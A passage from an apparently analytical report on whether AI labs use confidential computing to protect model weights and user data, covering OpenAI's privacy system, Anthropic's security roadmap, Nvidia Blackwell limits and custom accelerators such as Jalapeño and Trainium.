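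These companies need to advertise the protection because its purpose is to persuade users to share private data. Private Cloud Compute would be much less useful to Apple if nobody knew about it. A lab that uses a TEE to protect its weights gains nothing from telling the public and may prefer that thieves don't know. Public evidence is therefore much better for identifying who protects users' data than who protects weights.

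### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer customers

OpenAI has introduced a privacy system for business customers, but its announcement does not mention TEEs or confidential computing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some attempts at misuse are visible only across several requests, while customers with strict privacy rules do not want OpenAI to store those requests. Its answer is Private Safety Processing:

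1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across related requests.
3. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem, without the text.
4. The customer can investigate and decide whether to share the text with OpenAI.

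By November 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. Customer-held keys protect stored text, but a program has to decrypt the text to examine it. A TEE could protect the text during that step, and OpenAI has staff working on the idea. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team for privacy infrastructure, proposed combining confidential computing and attestation with safety checks in a USENIX talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He called the subject "an open area of exploration", which suggests it is closer to research than to a finished product.

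Anthropic initially took a different approach to misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic later planned to let companies with strict privacy rules store the data themselves or with certain cloud providers.

A lab that wants to inspect prompts for misuse has a reason to keep access to them. If it hides them from itself, it can still run automated checks inside the TEE, as Meta does with its message summaries, but investigating a subtle attack becomes harder. Such a lab can still use confidential computing for its weights. Anthropic designed its trusted loader, still early research in 2025, to protect both weights and user data.

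### Anthropic's security priorities

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals and deadlines, is better evidence of what the company chooses to work on. The May 2026 version includes long-range security research, which Anthropic calls "moonshot R&D", because the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target the company. The two projects were a mock research environment with extreme security and provable inference, which was meant to show that a model's outputs had not been tampered with.

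On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of this work from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to put the resources into a long list of ordinary security improvements due by July 2027, which it judged would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

Anthropic had become more optimistic by 19 October. In an update to the roadmap, it reported that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had not focused on matching physical protection, but it planned to deploy inference systems in such environments "in the near future". An isolated network keeps outsiders away from a server but does not by itself stop an administrator from reading the server's memory, so it complements a TEE rather than replacing it.

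Anthropic had also renamed provable inference "inference verification" and built a prototype, which runs on its production service, to check whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures exposed one harmless fault. This work protects the integrity of the model's output, whereas the labs' public requests to chipmakers were mostly about secrecy.

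The October update added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. Anthropic said these mattered more now that it was building its own data centres and deploying more "bare-metal" servers, which it runs without a cloud company's virtual machines. It cannot leave the security of its own machines to a cloud provider, so verified start-up and a hardware root of trust are more useful to it.

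Anthropic redacts part of its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so it may have unpublished goals for accelerators. Even so, it chose to put many ordinary improvements ahead of its most ambitious research. This makes sense even for a company that wants confidential computing, because an encrypted accelerator does not help much if a thief can copy the weights from somewhere else.

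### Do the labs want it less, or does it not fit yet?

The labs may make little visible use of confidential computing because they value it less than their statements suggest. They have known about it for years, and OpenAI tested its Whisper models on protected H100s in 2024. Many of the largest slowdowns come from software that a well-staffed lab could fix. If OpenAI or Anthropic considered the theft of weights an urgent danger, a 1% to 7.5% loss of speed would seem small in exchange for better protection.

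The other explanation is that the available hardware did not suit how labs run their largest models. Unlike Hopper, Blackwell encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs, but connections between servers remain a problem. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. This makes it harder to process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, which depends on fast transfers.

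Attestation is also weaker with several GPUs. On a B300 server, a program called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs can communicate. Yin and Wang point out that the operator runs this program and that the customer cannot use attestation to verify it or the resulting routes. Even a lab that does not trust its cloud provider therefore has to rely on it for part of the protection.

Model size alone is not a convincing reason to leave the protection off on Blackwell. The eight GPUs in Yin and Wang's B300 server had about 2.3 terabytes of usable memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than half of that. Labs also offer smaller models, which should be easier to protect. The hardware's limits are a good explanation for leaving the protection off in the largest services, which may use many servers for speed as well as memory, but not for leaving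 it off everywhere.

AI labs' low use of the protection probably has two causes. Their weights would benefit from protection that works across many servers, which Nvidia had not offered. The labs also seem unwilling to give up much speed or engineering time for the protection that exists. Low use could lead a chipmaker to stop investing or to fix what keeps customers away. Nvidia's work on faster serving software suggests that it is trying to fix these problems.

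Vera Rubin's rack-wide protection removes the eight-GPU limit, so it will be a better test of how much the labs want this protection. If they use it for their largest models in 2027, Blackwell's limits were probably the main obstacle. If the speed loss is small and they still leave it off, they probably want it less than they say. Nvidia may know before the public does, because it runs a service that checks its GPUs' attestations and could count how often customers use that service.

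## Chips designed by or with AI developers

A developer that designs its own accelerator, or helps a chipmaker design one, can ask for a security feature before the architecture is final. OpenAI designed Jalapeño with Broadcom's help, Anthropic advises Amazon on Trainium, and Google designs TPUs for its own models. As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these chips has the confidential computing that Nvidia builds into its GPUs.

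### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would build 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI would design the chips and systems while Broadcom led development and installation. The first chip was almost finished by October 2025.

OpenAI's claim of nine months from initial design to tape-out leaves out the early work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, speaking at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, counted from the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hires.

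| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing the chip |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned |
| 2027 | Production rises, with most of the output late in the year |

The whole process takes about 30 months, or two years if counted from the architecture concept. The two-year figure is the fairer comparison for an established chipmaker, which already has a team. It is three months longer than the short case used earlier to forecast when Nvidia could respond to public requests, but using it would not change which chip generation any of those requests could reach. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years, compared with about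 one year for Jalapeño.

OpenAI told Axios that it expected to deploy a limited number of systems with its Jalapeño chip in 2026 and more in 2027 (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report on 1 December that OpenAI was discussing a site with about 300 megawatts of the chips. Reuters could not verify the report. Three hundred megawatts would be 3% of the capacity in the Broadcom agreement.

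#### What OpenAI has disclosed about security

Jalapeño is a good test of OpenAI's priorities because OpenAI began designing it shortly after it published its request for chip security in May 2024, and no outside vendor could veto the chip's features. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, called for TEEs in accelerators in September 2025.

OpenAI (2026) nevertheless announced the chip in June without mentioning attestation, encryption or a root of trust. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, does not mention them either, nor does ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide account of the Hot Chips talk.

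OpenAI may not have mentioned the features because the presentations were about performance, or because it did not want to describe its defences to thieves. But it disclosed the chip's memory bandwidth, network and power use in detail, and Nvidia advertised confidential computing when it launched Hopper. If Jalapeño had all three properties that OpenAI wanted from GPUs in 2024, saying so would not have helped an attacker much and would have reassured customers who worry about privacy.

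The design choices that OpenAI did explain were about speed and power. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI aimed for the most work per watt because it is short of power for its data centres. It used AI to shrink the matrix-multiplication circuits by 10%, and said AI's work on the arithmetic circuits let it fit more computing power into the chip. An encryption engine would have left less space and electricity for computing.

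#### A design that would suit confidential computing

Some of OpenAI's design choices would make confidential computing slow Jalapeño less than it slows an Nvidia GPU. On Nvidia's chips, most of the slowdown comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes how OpenAI puts the entire inference loop into one program on the chip, so the CPU has far fewer instructions to send and encrypt. That program also resembles the fused kernels in the SL5 draft, which give an attacker fewer operations to rearrange.

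OpenAI also processes prompts and generates answers on the same group of chips, which avoids the direct server-to-server transfers that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks. It did this to save power and keep every chip available for either job. These choices don't keep data secret on their own, but they would make encryption easier to add in a later generation.

The layout of the racks shows where that encryption would have to go. Shan and colleagues describe a rack of AMD processors next to a rack of 128 Jalapeño chips. Eight external PCIe cables run across the front of the racks from each tray of processors to a tray of eight chips. If the weights travel through those cables unencrypted, someone standing in front of the racks could tap the cables. Further links, some of them optical, connect up to 2,048 chips across 16 racks. OpenAI's published descriptions do not cover encryption on any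 of these paths.

Physical access matters because OpenAI will not own all the buildings where the chips run. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in the June announcement that the companies would deploy the chips with Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI may therefore have to trust other companies' technicians with the chips, even if it owns the design.

#### What the job advertisements add

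OpenAI's advertisement for a hardware platform security architect shows that the company plans security work on its own chips. The architect would work with the company's design, verification and firmware teams, and with outside foundries and test facilities, "to develop secure silicon". Foundries and test facilities matter for security because a chip usually gets its secret identity key during manufacture.

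A pair of Jalapeño racks draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts could power up to 1,875 pairs, or 240,000 chips. To give each chip its own cryptographic identity, as OpenAI suggested for GPUs in 2024, OpenAI would have to create a secret key for each one and keep copies from leaking out of the factory.

A second OpenAI advertisement, *Hardware Security Engineer*, describes designing future secure hardware with vendors, so OpenAI appears to be working on both its own chips and other companies' chips. Neither advertisement is evidence that a feature has shipped. The architect's advertisement is undated, and whoever got the job may have started too late to change a chip that taped out in November 2025.

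Time to influence the security of OpenAI's second-generation chip may already be running out. OpenAI described that generation as "deep in development" in August 2026, while the third was only taking shape. HotHardware reports that the second is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. A security architect who joined in 2026 would probably have more influence on the third generation than on the second.

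### Anthropic's input into Trainium

Anthropic has direct access to the architects of Trainium, a chip it uses in very large numbers. Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, makes the chip. Its product director, Gadi Hutt, told Semafor that the two companies were working together before Amazon invested in Anthropic. When Amazon raised its total investment to $8 billion in 2024, Anthropic said it was helping Annapurna develop future generations of Trainium.

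Amazon confirmed in 2026 that Anthropic's feedback from training Claude helps shape the next generation of Trainium, which also benefits Amazon's other customers. But both companies describe this work as a way to train and run models better. Despite this access, Anthropic was still publicly asking for confidential computing in June 2025.

Anthropic has since become a much bigger customer. In April 2026, it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud technology, including the Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips.

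The agreement also gives Anthropic an option to buy later generations. That option may be more useful for security than the commitment, because Anthropic has already promised to spend money on the named chips but can still make buying Trainium5 conditional on a security feature. It could ask for that feature years before the chip's tape-out.

### What Amazon promised in 2024 and what it delivered

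In April 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced a plan to extend Nitro's encrypted processing from CPUs to accelerators. AWSInsider's *Nitro System AWS AI Security* (2024) reported the plan on 16 April, 17 days before OpenAI's post asking for protection for accelerators.

Until then, Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments for sensitive data, worked only on the CPU. Amazon wanted customers to be able to do the following on Trainium2 and on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs:

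1. The customer's application proves to Amazon's key-management service that it is the approved version.
2. The service lets the application decrypt the data only if the checks pass.
3. The application loads the data into the accelerator, isolated even from the customer's own administrators.

Amazon delivered an important part of this in 2025 with EC2 instance attestation. Amazon's product managers presented it as a way to protect models and data on GPUs and AI accelerators in a talk that year, transcribed in Zenn's *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*. According to AWS, it proves that a virtual machine is running only trusted software, drivers and start-up code.

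The proof comes from Amazon's Nitro hardware rather than from the accelerator. It covers the virtual machine, and the customer has to trust Amazon to have connected that machine to a genuine Trainium chip. The memory encryption that Amazon lists is for the host processors, which are its own Graviton chips and recent ones from AMD and Intel. It is unclear whether Trainium encrypts its own memory or its links to other Trainium chips, both of which matter for large models.

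Instance attestation would suit a design like Anthropic's trusted loader, which relies on a similar measurement of the virtual machine. Anthropic may have encouraged Amazon to build the feature, since the companies already worked together. But Amazon announced its plan 14 months before Anthropic described the loader, and banks and hospitals can use the feature too. Any influence Anthropic had is so far easier to see in the cloud service than in the chip.

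### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's TPUs are the strongest evidence that controlling a chip's design does not guarantee security features. Google began working on TPUs more than a decade ago. According to a Google representative, they still lacked confidential computing in October 2025, 17 months after Google DeepMind's safety framework called for it.

Google probably needed the feature less than other companies did, because it usually operates the servers that run its own models, and it apparently launched Private AI Compute without the feature. In June 2026, Anthropic's Clinton said that confidential computing on TPUs had progressed but didn't specify how, so Google may have added something since.

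The missing demand could come from outside customers. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs. The agreement covers computing capacity, not a role in the chip's design. Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, sells Anthropic racks of them. A year later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) reported that OpenAI also intended to buy TPUs and that Oracle would offer them in its cloud.

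OpenAI would then be running its models on chips from Google, a competitor, and possibly in Google's data centres. It would have good reason to want to prevent Google's staff from reading its weights, and Google would have a commercial reason to provide that protection. The terms of the deal were not final, so OpenAI could still have asked for it.

It is unclear what attestation or encryption Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips offer. Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that neither company's chip programme had made a successful start, although both had been working on chips for much longer than OpenAI. Meta reportedly planned to start producing its next chip in September.

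### A chip of Anthropic's own

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was forming a team to design chips for Claude. It gave no timetable and did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reportedly talked to Samsung about manufacturing.

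24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's chip team still had only 15 people in November, and that they said Claude was already speeding up their work. If Anthropic matched OpenAI's 30 months from first hires to deployment, a team formed in August 2026 would have a chip in service around February 2029.

Anthropic's stated aim is to run Claude faster and more efficiently, but now is a better time to add security than later. The company already has a list of requirements in the design guide it wrote with Pattern Labs. It could also use Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, instead of inventing its own. A small team may still prefer to leave out whatever it can, because every extra circuit adds a possible fault to a first chip.

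### The cases compared

| Chip | Who sets the requirements | Time from start to deployment | Security disclosed | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom turning the design into a chip | About 30 months, if OpenAI meets its plan | None in its launch material | SemiAnalysis watched speed tests, not security tests |
| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon, with feedback from Anthropic | Not established | Nitro isolation and attestation of the virtual machine | NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design |
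| Google's TPU | Google | Not established | No confidential computing on the chip as of October 2025 | An outside audit of Private AI Compute, not of the chip alone |
| Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA | Microsoft and Meta | Not established | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's planned chip | Anthropic | No timetable | None yet | None yet |

Trainium has the best-documented protection, although Anthropic does not control its design. Amazon rents Trainium to outside customers, so it has to convince them that Amazon employees cannot read their data. OpenAI does not have to do this for Jalapeño because it keeps the chip for its own use.

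### What proof of influence looks like

Microsoft is a large buyer that changed the security of PC processors. In November 2020, it announced Pluton, a security processor of its own design, and said AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would build it into their chips. Pluton keeps keys inside the main processor, so a thief cannot steal them by tapping the wires to a separate security chip. AMD launched its Ryzen 6000 processors with Pluton in January 2022.

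Public sources show which company wanted the feature, what design it supplied, which vendors agreed and what product resulted. Microsoft had used an earlier version in its Xbox One console, which had an AMD processor, so AMD knew the design long before the announcement. Microsoft's three years of work with Nvidia on confidential GPUs is almost as well documented, but the original request is missing from the record. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published anything comparable for an accelerator.

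Although Microsoft runs one of the largest clouds, its leverage here came mainly from Windows. A PC processor that does not suit Windows has a small market, whereas Nvidia can sell other customers a GPU that OpenAI dislikes. But an AI developer could copy the other part of Microsoft's method by designing and testing a security circuit in its own chip, then offering the finished design to Nvidia or AMD. The vendor would then have less engineering to pay for and fewer doubts about whether the circuit works.

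### Is designing a chip the strongest lever?

OpenAI can decide what goes into one chip, Jalapeño, without persuading anyone outside the company except the partners that build it. It can also make changes later than an outside customer could, because a merchant vendor with many customers would find it harder to accept a late request from one of them. OpenAI said at Hot Chips that it refined the specification during the design work and made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL.

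Cost is not a serious obstacle for the largest labs. Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources in NDTV's report. The earlier example used the same figure for a single security feature at Nvidia, so it probably overstated the feature's cost.

A developer that makes its own chip does not have to wait for a vendor to agree to add a security feature, but it still has to design, test and manufacture the chip. OpenAI moved extremely fast and still needed about 30 months for its first chip, and it appears to have focused on performance. If a company started now, its own secure chip would arrive at about the same time as a new Nvidia generation that includes the feature.

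A secure chip protects only the copies of a model's weights that run on it. Jalapeño cannot train new models, and OpenAI says it will keep making wide use of accelerators from Nvidia and other partners. If OpenAI runs the same model on a well-protected Jalapeño and a poorly protected GPU, the better chip hardly reduces the risk of theft. To protect its most valuable models, OpenAI would have to keep them off the weaker hardware, including during training, or get the other vendors to make that hardware more secure.

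Users can have less reason to trust a developer's own chip than Nvidia's, because the same company would run the server and vouch for its hardware, as with Apple's and Google's private services. This isn't a problem when OpenAI is protecting its own weights, but a hospital worried about its patients' data would have less assurance unless an outsider audited the chip.

#### Will merchant vendors follow?

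TechInsights argues that OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, gives the company "negotiating leverage with NVIDIA (and others)". OpenAI does have leverage over price and performance, because it can move some of its work to Jalapeño. It has much less leverage over security, because it has disclosed no protection on the chip that Nvidia would have to match.

OpenAI also has no plans to sell the chip. Ho told Axios that the company needs so many that it cannot imagine when it could sell any. Nvidia therefore does not risk losing banks and governments to Jalapeño. Amazon could put more pressure on Nvidia through Trainium, because it can offer other customers whatever Anthropic persuades it to build.

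A developer could still influence merchant vendors by showing that strong protection is practical. OpenAI has already invited SemiAnalysis into its laboratory to watch Jalapeño run a public speed benchmark. It could also let outside researchers try to read a model's weights from the host, as the SL5 draft would require, and publish how much the protection slows a full rack. If the chip passed with only a small slowdown, Nvidia and AMD would find it harder to tell other customers that the feature was too expensive.
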